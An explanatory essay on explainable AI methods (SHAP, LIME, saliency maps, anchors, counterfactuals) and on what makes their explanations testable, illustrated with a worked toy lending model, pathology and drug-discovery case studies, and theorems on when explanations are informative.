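# Testable explanations of AI systems in risk governance and public trust

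## Explanations of AI systems and who uses them

Explainable AI (XAI) methods explain to people why an AI system gave a particular output or how the system works. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice, according to Martens, Shmueli and colleagues in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). Today's methods deal mostly with machine learning, in which a program learns its rule from data, and they are in ordinary commercial use. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's survey of British finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms were already using AI. Of the respondents that used it, 81% used some explanation method, the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*. The most popular methods were ranking the inputs by importance and calculating Shapley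 values, which divide an output among the inputs.

### Why a trained model is hard to read

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose the form of the formula and the data, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the data. Nobody writes down a reason for any single value. This hardly matters in a small model, because a person can follow a decision tree with three splits from top to bottom, or see how much each input adds in a linear formula. Lundberg and Lee write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that the best explanation of such a model is the model itself. A random forest pools the outputs of perhaps a thousand trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through many layers, where the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. A person could read every parameter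 of either model and still not understand how it produces its outputs.

The general-purpose models behind chatbots are even harder to explain. They have billions or trillions of parameters and represent information across many artificial neurons, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. Techniques for examining a model's internals exist, but they need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

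One response is to use a readable model from the start. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI site, advises this wherever possible but warns that readable models may be less accurate. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that a readable model can perform about as well as an opaque one on well-structured data with meaningful inputs. Organisations often choose an opaque model anyway, for its accuracy on their data or because ready-made software saves them work. They then need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Most such methods produce approximate explanations. These may be faithful, meaning they correctly describe how the model behaves or computes, or merely plausible, meaning people find them convincing.

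### The main kinds of explanation

A very small model, used by an invented lender, makes the kinds of explanation easy to compare. The model has two inputs. x₁ is 1 if the applicant has sufficient income and 0 if not, and x₂ is 1 if the applicant has no arrears and 0 if they do. The score is f = x₁ × x₂, and the lender approves any score above 0.5. All four combinations of inputs are equally common among applicants, so the average score is 1/4. One applicant has insufficient income but no arrears (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1), so the score is 0 and the lender refuses the loan. Readers can understand this model without software, so they can check each explanation against the whole model.

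**Feature attribution** gives each input a number for its share in the output. The best-known method, SHAP, comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among the players. Here the inputs are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between this applicant's score and the average. Let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in a set S keep the applicant's values and the remaining inputs vary as they do across the population. With d inputs in all, the attribution to input j is

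φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the average score when input j joins those already fixed. The first is a weight: if one fixes the inputs one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before j. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, use this version. The original definition in Lundberg and Lee averages only over cases that share the fixed values, which makes no difference when the inputs are independent, as they are at this lender.

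Four averages are all the calculation needs.

| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | Average score v |
|---|---|
| None | 1/4 |
| Income only (x₁ = 0) | 0 |
| Arrears only (x₂ = 1) | 1/2 |
| Both | 0 |

With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each has weight 1/2. If income comes first, it moves the average from 1/4 to 0, a change of −1/4. If it comes after arrears, it moves the average from 1/2 to 0, a change of −1/2. Hence

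φ₁ (income) = ½ × (−1/4) + ½ × (−1/2) = −3/8.

Arrears, coming first, moves the average from 1/4 to 1/2. Coming second, it changes nothing, because the score is already 0. Hence

φ₂ (arrears) = ½ × (1/4) + ½ × 0 = +1/8.

The two attributions sum to −1/4, which is the applicant's score of 0 minus the average of 1/4. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values, among methods that add up one number per input, combine it with two other properties: an absent input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

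The theorem determines the values but not how to interpret them. The +1/8 for a clean payment record comes from the step in which income is still unknown, and so from other, hypothetical applicants. The clean record did not raise this applicant's score, because with insufficient income the score is 0 with or without arrears. The number of sets doubles with every added input and passes a billion at thirty, so software usually estimates the values from samples. Martens and colleagues warn that two estimates for the same case, from different random starting points, can rank different inputs first.

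*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the other widely used attribution method, which does not use game theory. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The formula only has to match the model well near the case in question, which the paper calls local fidelity, and it may fail elsewhere. For the invented lender, a linear formula fitted to all four combinations with equal weight is −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2, which gives the refused applicant 1/4 instead of 0. More weight near the applicant would shrink that error but enlarge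 others, because no linear formula can reproduce a product.

**Saliency maps** do a similar job for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how fast a network's score for a class, such as "dog", changes when each pixel changes slightly. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. The resulting map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, and these can be expected to coincide with the object. If the lender's two inputs are treated as continuous, the gradient at the refused applicant is 1 for income and 0 for arrears, whereas SHAP gave arrears 1/8. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a person who receives only one result may not know which measure it is.

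**Anchors** are if-then rules whose condition, when met, nearly always keeps the output the same, whatever the other inputs are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed them in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), partly because a LIME explanation doesn't indicate how far from the original case it still holds. An anchor's precision is the share of cases meeting the condition that get the same output, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the condition. For the refused applicant, "if income is insufficient, the lender refuses" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. Precision alone is not enough, because a rule that fits only the applicant's own case is perfectly precise but useless. In the paper's trials on income data and hospital readmissions, each model had 400 trees, yet two short rules accounted, with high precision, for 65% of cases in the first data set and 81% in the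 second.

**Counterfactual explanations** give a change to the input that would have led to a different output, without giving the reasons for the original output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Everything else stays constant, and the change should be as small as possible. For the invented lender, the counterfactual is sufficient income, which raises the score from 0 to 1. Larger models usually have many counterfactuals for one decision, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several, chosen with regard to what the person can change. Günther and colleagues note that in practice a search program finds the change and may miss the smallest one.

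**Explanations in words** are the most familiar kind and the least exact. Early rule-based programs could display the rule that had produced their advice. Wachter and colleagues cite a system that recommended a tax cut because its preconditions, high inflation and trade deficits, were present. Neural networks contain no such rule, so researchers have trained systems on explanations that people wrote for the same predictions. Liao and Varshney call the result a "complete approximation", useful to lay people who want some sense of whether a prediction is sound. Large language models write fluent reasons for their own answers on request. The lender could also explain its decision in a sentence. "We could not approve your application because of your income" happens to be faithful, but "Your income and payment history did not meet our criteria" sounds equally reasonable and is false about the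 payment history.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

All these methods start from a model, but people often want to know about the things the model's data describe. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) calls explaining the model XAI in the narrow sense, and uses a broad sense for work that also explains those things. A method can serve one aim without the other. Particle physicists statistically removed certain physical quantities from the data of a neural network that sorted signals from background, and its performance collapsed. This showed them which information the network used, but nothing about how it used it. AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the structure of proteins, solved a prediction problem that had stood for half a century, but biologists still lacked an account of why proteins fold as they do.

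The same confusion arises with credit decisions. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question of why the applicant is not creditworthy. The attribution of −3/8 to income answers only the first. It follows from the lender's formula and the mix of applicants, so it would be the same even if people with low incomes repaid their loans more reliably than anyone else. One can check a claim about the model by running the model on other inputs, but checking a claim about borrowers requires data on who repaid, and possibly an experiment, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of a bad model provides neither.

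### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*Developers* use explanations to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME traced its outputs to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure would have trusted the program. In the interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), people debugging models were the most common users of explanations, ahead of the public, though the field's rhetoric tends to focus on the public.

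*Deciding professionals*, such as doctors and loan officers, must choose whether to act on a system's output. The explanation they need depends on what they are doing. In Liao and Varshney's example, a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and the system's reasoning about a particular patient when treating that patient.

A *supervisor* may be a public regulator, an auditor or a control department inside a bank. Supervisors judge whether the system as a whole is fair, safe and lawful, so single cases interest them mainly as samples. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman compared statements of purpose and found that engineers stressed controlling and improving the system, while policy bodies stressed protection against bias, compliance and people's agency in decisions about them.

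The *affected person* is the person the system helps make a decision about. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for this person: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. Some laws require organisations to provide an explanation for such purposes. The affected person usually has the least technical knowledge of the four and the least access to the system.

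One document will rarely satisfy everyone who uses explanations of an AI system. A table of SHAP values that helps a developer may be unintelligible to a loan applicant, and a counterfactual that helps the applicant may disclose an income threshold the bank regards as proprietary. The organisation that writes the explanation also has its own interests. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman what income and job tenure would have secured the loan, but withholds a second counterfactual, equally true of the model, showing that changing only her gender would also have secured it.

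These conflicts matter most in high-stakes uses, where a wrong output can seriously damage someone's health, liberty, livelihood or prospects. The usual examples are medicine, lending, hiring, university admission and criminal justice. In these uses, explanations also become part of risk governance, meaning the rules, institutions and procedures by which people identify, judge, control and answer for risks. The International Risk Governance Council's *What do we mean by 'Risk Governance'?* gives a similarly broad definition that covers traditions as well as formal processes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes risk governance within a single company more concretely, as "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done".

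Explanations of AI systems are difficult to verify. For example, a lender's letter might attribute a rejection to unstable employment when the model does not use employment at all. The applicant sees only one decision and one explanation, and the false explanation sounds as plausible as a true one would. A loan officer can compare the letter with other cases but may be unable to run the model on altered inputs, and a supervisor may see only what the lender provides. The developer can run the model at will, but this helps only if the explanation is testable, meaning that it is precise enough to imply predictions that an available check could show to be false.

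## What makes an explanation testable

The idea that explanations should imply predictions is older than machine learning. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that the same argument can be used to explain an event or to predict it. To explain where a cannonball landed, one deduces its path from Newton's laws and the angle and speed of the shot. Anyone who had deduced this beforehand would have predicted the landing place. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction.

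Critics soon found cases in which people had a prediction or an explanation but not both. A falling barometer helps people predict rain but does not explain it, and evolutionary biologists can explain how a species evolved even though nobody could have predicted it. By the late 1960s most philosophers had abandoned the idea. Heather Douglas argued in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that they had abandoned too much. In Douglas's view, a scientific explanation need not have predicted the event it explains, but it must enable people to make further predictions and check them. Rudyard Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots fails this requirement because it gives a cause but no way to work out which other animals should have spots.

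Karl Popper had already argued that a theory is scientific only if some observation could contradict it. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised a similar complaint against colleagues who looked for a useful purpose behind every trait. A trait may survive because it never did enough harm for natural selection to remove it. But with enough effort someone can always think of a purpose, so no observation could prove these colleagues wrong. Philosophers still call such explanations "just so stories", after Kipling's book. Each explanation needs its own test, and Boge and Mosig add that not all explanations by natural selection are just so stories, since biologists have derived consequences from particular ones and tested them successfully.

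Saliency maps make it easy to invent plausible but untested explanations. If the bright pixels lie on a dog's ears, an observer may conclude that the network recognises dogs by their ears. If the pixels had been on the snout, the same observer would have given an equally convincing explanation about snouts. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos made an early call for falsifiable research in interpretability, the study of how models work. They argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, which had in some cases led to illusory progress, and gave as examples saliency maps and studies that assign a meaning to a single artificial neuron. They wanted researchers to start from intuitions, but then turn them into clear hypotheses and try to refute them.

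### Two conditions

Boge and Mosig argue that explanations built with XAI methods should meet the standard of scientific explanations, partly because people already use AI in medicine and drug development, where mistakes have serious consequences. For an explanation to be testable, they say, there must be definable circumstances in which people would reject it, and it must be precise enough for someone to state those circumstances.

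The invented lender's model multiplies its two inputs, so it refused an applicant with a clean payment record but insufficient income. If the refusal letter reads "we considered your application as a whole", the explanation meets neither condition, because no behaviour of the model would conflict with it. "With sufficient income, you would have received the loan" meets both. The developer can run the model with sufficient income and the same payment record, and if the score stays at or below 0.5, the explanation is false. The applicant cannot test the explanation this way because they cannot run the model.

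A vague claim is more likely to be true than a precise one, but it is harder to test. Douglas compares two explanations of rising global temperatures. The first, "Something in the planet's condition is changing," is almost certainly right. The second, that greenhouse gases trap more heat, is riskier, but Douglas prefers it because it gives researchers many more ways to find out whether it is wrong. A lender that wants to avoid complaints has an incentive to choose the vaguer kind of explanation.

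### Rivals instead of refutation

Most tests are less clear-cut than the lender's. For example, an anchor, or if-then rule, might have a stated precision of 95%. A tester runs 100 cases that meet the rule's condition and gets the predicted output in 93. This is only weak evidence against the rule, because a rule with a true precision of 95% would score 93 or lower in about 23% of such tests. A score of 85 would be much stronger evidence, but such a rule could still produce it, and any cut-off the tester chooses is partly arbitrary.

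Boge and Mosig don't follow Popper all the way, partly because of this arbitrariness and partly because philosophers have struggled even to define falsifiability. They instead adopt graded confirmation, in which evidence makes an explanation more or less probable compared with its rivals. In the example, a result of exactly 93 is more than 500 times as probable if the rule's precision is 95% as it is if the precision is 80%. The result doesn't strictly rule out either figure, but it leaves little reason to believe the lower one.

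Boge and Mosig draw on the philosopher Jonah Schupbach to describe how to test one explanation against another. Both explanations account for what people already know, but they are incompatible, or accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain. A good test checks for something that people would expect to see if one explanation were true and expect not to see if the other were. For example, Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving on water, which either a vital force in living matter or molecular forces in the water could explain. He then saw the same motion in inanimate grains, which molecular forces could explain but a vital force could not.

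Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, proposed a measure of how far an explanation H reduces the surprise of some evidence E:

power(E, H) = [ P(H | E) − P(H | not E) ] / [ P(H | E) + P(H | not E) ]

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given that E occurs, and P(H | not E) is the probability of H given that E does not occur. The measure equals 1 if H guarantees E, 0 if H makes no difference to E, and −1 if H rules out E.

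Suppose a network sorts tissue images into cancerous and healthy, and a map of the regions it relies on has bright areas. One explanation, H, is that the bright areas are tumour. Its rival, H′, is that the network has merely picked out the lightest pixels. Before the test each has a probability of 0.5. A laboratory then stains the tissue to make tumours visible. The evidence E is that the stained tumours match the bright areas, which has a probability of 0.9 under H and 0.1 under H′. (All these numbers are invented.)

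The overall probability of a match is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence,

P(H | E) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9

P(H | not E) = (0.5 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.1

power(E, H) = (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

A match therefore raises the probability of the tumour explanation from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers its rival's to 0.1. A mismatch would have done the reverse, so the test could have counted strongly against the tumour explanation. If a second test has the same probabilities and, whichever explanation is true, its result doesn't depend on the first result, another match raises the probability of the tumour explanation from 0.9 to about 0.99.

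Changing the numbers shows when a test is worth less.

| Probability of H before the test | Probability of E under H | Probability of E under H′ | Power of H | Probability of H after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

In the second row, both explanations predict the evidence equally well, so observing it leaves their probabilities unchanged. This would happen if the laboratory only checked that the network sorts images correctly in a data set where tumours also happen to be light. The explanation in the third row was improbable to begin with. Its explanatory power is higher than in the first row because the evidence was more surprising beforehand, yet it ends up no more probable than its rival. Explanatory power is therefore not a measure of truth, and Schupbach and Sprenger state that their measure applies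 to any potential explanation, including false ones.

They derived the formula from seven conditions that they thought any measure should satisfy. Crupi and Tentori disputed most of these conditions in 2012, but the case for testing depends little on this exact formula, since Bayes' theorem alone gives the probabilities in the last column. A more practical weakness is that the calculation covers only the explanations someone has thought of. If the network responds to a dye that the hospital uses only on cancer samples, the tumour explanation may score higher than the light-pixel explanation and still be false.

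### Testable does not mean true

A second applicant to the invented lender has both insufficient income and arrears. In its letter, the lender states that clearing the arrears would have secured the loan. This explanation is testable, but it is false because with the arrears cleared and the income unchanged, the score would be 0 × 1 = 0. An explanation is testable or not before anyone runs the test, and its faithfulness determines what result a sound test should give.

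An explanation can be faithful to a model's behaviour or to its computation, and the two may need different tests. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues call a match with the model's outputs external fidelity and a match with its reasoning internal fidelity. A decision tree can reproduce a network's outputs without sharing its reasoning, because many different functions may fit the same outputs about equally well. Running the model on more cases can show that a tree gives wrong outputs, but it may never show that a tree reaches the right outputs differently from the network.

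A plausible explanation still needs to be tested. Researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and careless statistics made the fish appear to have brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar results in AI, where several kinds of explanation method, including feature attribution, produce plausible-looking explanations of networks whose parameters are random. These networks have learned nothing, so they have no learned strategy to explain. Douglas gives a psychological reason for caution, citing J. D. Trout's argument that a feeling of understanding can come from overconfidence and hindsight.

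It is also not enough for an explanation to be reproducible. A lender's software could print "insufficient income and poor payment history" on every refusal. Two employees who ran it on the same case would get the same sentence, but for an applicant with no arrears, it would be wrong both times. Estimated SHAP values, however, can vary from run to run and still be precise enough to check.

A model's accuracy is separate from whether its explanations are true. Boge and Mosig observe that, in standard model development, the only testable claim that comes with an output is that it matches the right answer. A bank may show that its model predicts defaults very well and still give applicants false reasons for the predictions, or it may give faithful explanations of a model that predicts defaults badly.

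### Tumour maps and tissue staining

*A Framework for Falsifiable Explanations of Machine Learning Models* (Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues, 2021) makes testability part of the definition of an explanation. In this framework, a model uses its data to produce a label, such as "cancer", and something a person can interpret, such as a map of highlighted regions. An explanation is a falsifiable hypothesis that connects the map to the physical sample the data came from, so the map alone is not an explanation. Because the hypothesis is about the sample, researchers can test it with a new experiment instead of looking at the same image again.

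They applied this to bowel cancer, using 100 tissue samples with tumours and 100 without. An infrared microscope recorded 427 wavelengths at every point, far more than a person could take in by eye. The network was trained only on whether each image came from a cancerous or a healthy sample, not on where the tumour was. It produced a map with a value between 0 and 1 at each point and classified the image from that map alone. The hypothesis was that high values mark tumour and associated tissue.

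Infrared imaging leaves the tissue intact, so the researchers could then stain the same sections with haematoxylin and eosin, the dyes pathologists routinely use. A pathologist marked the tumour regions on three stained sections that the network had not been trained on. The researchers compared these marks with the network's map using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. All three scores were above 0.5, which Schuhmacher and colleagues call good agreement.

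The hypothesis could have failed this test, since highlighted areas scattered over healthy tissue would have counted heavily against it. But the result is less impressive than "good agreement" suggests. The highlighted areas consistently lay inside the regions the pathologist had marked, so a Dice score just above 0.5 means that the map covers only a little over a third of the marked area. Schuhmacher and colleagues attribute part of the gap to poor image quality, which made the marking difficult. The pathologist also marked tumour-related tissue broadly, including places that might contain no tumour cells, which made it easier for a highlighted area to fall inside. The paper gives no score below which the hypothesis would have failed, although Boge and Mosig's first condition requires something like one. The sample of three sections is also very small.

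The design has an advantage over most medical heatmaps because the network computes its label from the map alone, so any highlighted area contributes to the label. A map from another method may match the tumour well but highlight areas that have little effect on the output. In *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers*, researchers altered patches of tissue in the images to see whether the outputs of breast cancer models changed. The models' attention maps, which many people use as explanations, often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the output. Staining would not have revealed this, because it identifies the tissue without testing how the model uses it.

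### Two harder cases

Locating a tumour leaves little room for rival theories about biology. Boge and Mosig discuss two further cases in which researchers wanted to use an explanation of a model to learn about the world.

The first concerns microsatellites, short repeated stretches of DNA. In some tumours the genes for repairing copying errors are defective, and the microsatellites become unstable. Doctors want to identify these tumours because instability helps predict whether immune therapy will work. Wagner and colleagues (2023) trained a network that identifies them from tissue images accurately enough for clinical use. It also produces eight heatmaps, one of which showed that the network used mucus-rich regions as a sign of instability. This agreed with what biologists already knew about how such tumours develop.

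Boge and Mosig do not accept this agreement as a test of the biological explanation, though it is reassuring. The researchers needed the known mechanism to interpret the heatmaps, so they could not also count the heatmaps as a successful prediction from it. For a real test, the heatmaps would have had to point to something not already included in the accepted mechanism, which researchers could then have looked for in new samples.

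Philosophers call fitting an explanation to known evidence "accommodation". Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, report considerable disagreement about how much less it is worth than prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* reports John Maynard Keynes's argument that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually had some other reason for it, whereas a hypothesis made to fit the data may have no other support. Douglas favours Peter Lipton's argument that a successful prediction assures us the scientist did not adjust the theory to suit the result. Lipton's point seems the most useful for explanations of AI, because a person looking at a heatmap can easily adjust the explanation to suit it.

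The second case comes from drug research, where chemists want to know why some compounds act on two biological targets, such as two different proteins. Feldmann and Bajorath (2021) trained models to tell dual-target from single-target compounds for one pair of targets. When they tried the models on another pair, the results were typically no better than guessing. No general structural feature seemed to be responsible, but some features could still matter for particular pairs.

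In a follow-up, Feldmann and colleagues used Shapley values to find the parts of each molecule that contributed most to the output "dual-target". They marked the parts that came up most often across compounds, and in two quite different compounds the marked atoms formed caffeine. If the model treated caffeine as a sign of dual-target behaviour, it should also have misclassified single-target compounds that contain caffeine. There were only a few of these, but the model misclassified almost all of them, which is good evidence for this explanation.

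Whether caffeine causes dual-target behaviour in such compounds is a question about chemistry. Shapley values can't settle it, since a model may rely on anything that merely accompanies the cause. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a different class of caffeine-containing molecules, which acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Under Douglas's definition, this 2008 result can count as a prediction of a 2021 hypothesis, because the definition depends on whether the person making the prediction already knew the result, not on when the event took place.

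Boge and Mosig regard this case as a success and call the caffeine hypothesis the only reasonable explanation left. That claim is too strong, because the single-target compounds that the model got wrong also contain caffeine, so caffeine cannot be sufficient for dual-target behaviour. A literature search is also a weaker test than an experiment planned in advance, because supporting studies are easier to find than unpublished studies. Boge and Mosig describe a better test, which is to collect varied groups of compounds with and without caffeine and compare how often the compounds in each group act on two targets. The evidence so far confirms the hypothesis only in the graded sense of making it more probable.

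### Idealised explanations and different audiences

Some philosophers doubt that explanations of AI should be tested this way. Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that XAI methods resemble the idealised models used in science. Physicists learn a great deal from frictionless planes, although no such plane exists. A LIME explanation replaces a complicated model with a simple formula that the model does not contain. A test that rejects every strictly false explanation will reject many that help people understand.

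One reply comes from Boge and Mosig's account of representation. Engineers can use a model ship with the right proportions but the wrong materials to learn how the real ship will move in a canal. The model's accuracy is a matter of degree and depends on the purpose. A fair test of an idealised explanation therefore covers what the explanation is supposed to get right. The linear formula for the invented lender, −1/4 + x₁/2 + x₂/2, is off by 1/4 for every kind of applicant, so it fails completely as an account of the exact scores. It still passes as an account of who gets a loan, because it stays on the correct side of the 0.5 threshold in all four cases. But someone who uses it to claim that sufficient income always adds half a point is wrong, because sufficient income adds nothing for an applicant with arrears.

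This reply works only if people state the purpose and the permitted error before the test. Otherwise a provider can call any mistake an idealisation once somebody finds it, and no test can show that the explanation is wrong.

In a passage that Boge and Mosig quote in a talk, Andrés Páez calls current explanations in AI incommensurable with those that philosophers of science discuss. In 2019 he proposed starting from what the people concerned need in order to understand a model, and relaxing the demand that an explanation be strictly true. On this view, no single standard will suit both a doctor and a loan applicant, because they need different things.

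Müller and colleagues use Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science to separate an explanation's agreement with a model's outputs from its fit to the user's preferences. Van Fraassen requires a theory to be empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with the observations. Scientists may then choose between adequate theories on practical grounds, such as simplicity. Müller and colleagues treat an explanation of a model as drawn from such a theory. The theory must agree with every output observed so far, predict outputs on unseen cases to a standard set in advance, and allow revision when new outputs contradict it. The user's preferences, such as how long the rules may be, apply only after these requirements are met. A loan applicant can therefore receive one counterfactual and an auditor a long table, but running the same model can show either explanation to be wrong.

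The claim that an explanation suits a certain audience can have testable consequences. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) define interpretability relative to a particular user, who has a given vocabulary and limited time to reason. They derive constraints on the model from this description of the user and measure how far the model violates them. For example, if a model supposedly recognises an apple by its small size and round shape, and the user understands both terms, then changing the picture's background should not change the output. Researchers can also test whether a particular loan applicant understands an explanatory letter, but that test needs applicants as well as runs of the model.

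## When an explanation rules nothing out

An explanation can be precise and correctly calculated and still leave the main question unanswered. The invented lender's refused applicant had insufficient income, no arrears and a score of 0. The SHAP values were −3/8 for income and +1/8 for arrears. Suppose the lender had used a different model, g, instead of f.

| Type of applicant | Score under f | Score under g |
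|---|---|---|
| Insufficient income, arrears | 0 | −1 |
| Sufficient income, arrears | 0 | 2 |
| Insufficient income, no arrears (this applicant) | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficient income, no arrears | 1 | 0 |

The average score is 1/4 under both models. Under g, fixing income alone at the applicant's value gives an average of −1/2, and fixing arrears alone gives 0. Hence

φ₁ (income) = ½ × (−1/2 − 1/4) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −3/8

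φ₂ (arrears) = ½ × (0 − 1/4) + ½ × (0 + 1/2) = +1/8.

These are the same values as under f. An applicant who sees −3/8 next to income will probably conclude that a higher income would help. That is true under f, but under g the score would stay at 0 and the lender would refuse again. A lender would be foolish to use g, which approves only people who have both sufficient income and arrears, but the explanation doesn't exclude it.

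Any model with the scores t − 1, 2 − 2t, 0 and t, in the order of the table, gives this applicant the same SHAP values. Here t is the score for someone with sufficient income and no arrears. Setting t to 1 gives f, and setting it to 0 gives g. The applicant wants to know t, but t could be any number without changing the SHAP values.

### Comparing what is possible before and after

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues turn this problem into a general definition. They begin with a class F, which contains every model the recipient considers possible. Once the recipient learns the output f(x₀) for a case x₀, only some of these remain:

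F_predict = { h in F : h(x₀) = f(x₀) }

The explanation E may then narrow the set further:

F_explain = { h in F_predict : E(h, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

A case can have several valid counterfactuals or anchors, so for these F_explain keeps every model for which the given explanation would be valid.

An explanation is *non-trivial* if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, even by a single model. To be *informative*, it must also limit how the model can behave on other cases. More exactly, there must be a positive probability that, on a random sample of n cases, some model in F_predict produces outputs that no model in F_explain can match. A method is informative for a class of models if this holds, with a large enough n, for every model in the class and almost every case.

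Both definitions follow Popper's idea that a claim has content only if it excludes something. Informativeness adds that what is excluded must be visible in the model's outputs. If an explanation is uninformative, any outputs a tester gets on a random sample could have come from some model that fits the explanation, so the tester can never strictly refute it this way.

An explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful but trivial. The gradient of a decision tree is a less obvious failure. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps at a split, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that it is zero at x₀ excludes trees that split exactly there, so the explanation is non-trivial. But one can move such a split very slightly without changing the output for any case in the sample, so the explanation is still uninformative.

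Informativeness is an easy standard to meet. The lender's SHAP values meet it because they exclude, for example, any model that gives 0 to both the first and the last type of applicant in the table, but they don't answer the applicant's question. Günther and colleagues accordingly treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

The result also depends on what the recipient already knows. Suppose the lender has stated that all scores lie between 0 and 1. The first score in the family, t − 1, can't be negative, and the last, t, can't exceed 1, so t must be 1. An applicant who knows this range, and knows that all four types of applicant are equally common, could work out the entire model from the same two SHAP values.

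### The theorems

Günther and colleagues prove results for four kinds of explanation for models that use tabular data. They assume that the inputs vary continuously and that the explanations contain no calculation errors.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the size of the gradient; all polynomials | Functions with limits on both the size of the gradient and how fast it changes; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
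| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if precision is below 100% | Trees up to a fixed depth; trees of any depth, if precision is 100% |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions, if a closer counterfactual may exist | Trees up to a fixed depth; all the classes on the left, if no closer counterfactual exists |

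The negative proofs all start with any model that has the right output at x₀ and any finite random sample of other cases. They then alter the model to fit the explanation without changing its outputs on the sample. If this is always possible, the explanation rules out nothing that the sample could reveal.

For gradients, the alteration is a tiny bend around x₀. The sample almost certainly contains no case at exactly x₀, so the function can take any slope there and return to its original values before the nearest sampled case. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't prevent this, but limiting how fast its slope can change does, because the slope at x₀ then has to persist for some distance.

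SHAP depends on much more of the model, but a deep enough tree can still evade it when inputs are continuous. The SHAP values at x₀ depend on the overall average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one input value with x₀. A random sample almost never includes anyone who exactly matches the applicant's income or any other input. The tree can therefore put a tiny box around each sampled case, give it any output, and adjust the outputs in some other region to restore the average, all without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, or end points, so a large enough sample leaves too few for these adjustments.

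The negative result applies even to models that add up a separate function of each input, provided those functions are trees of unlimited depth. These models are usually SHAP's best case because it recovers each input's contribution exactly. But knowing what an applicant's income contributed doesn't help predict what a slightly different income would contribute.

An anchor with 95% precision allows exceptions, unlike one with 100% precision, and a deep decision tree can place those exceptions on whichever cases happen to be in the sample. Similarly, an ordinary counterfactual fixes the decision at only one point, and the decision may flip back right beside it. The *closest* counterfactual covers a whole region, because every case nearer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. The search programs used in practice are not guaranteed to find the closest one.

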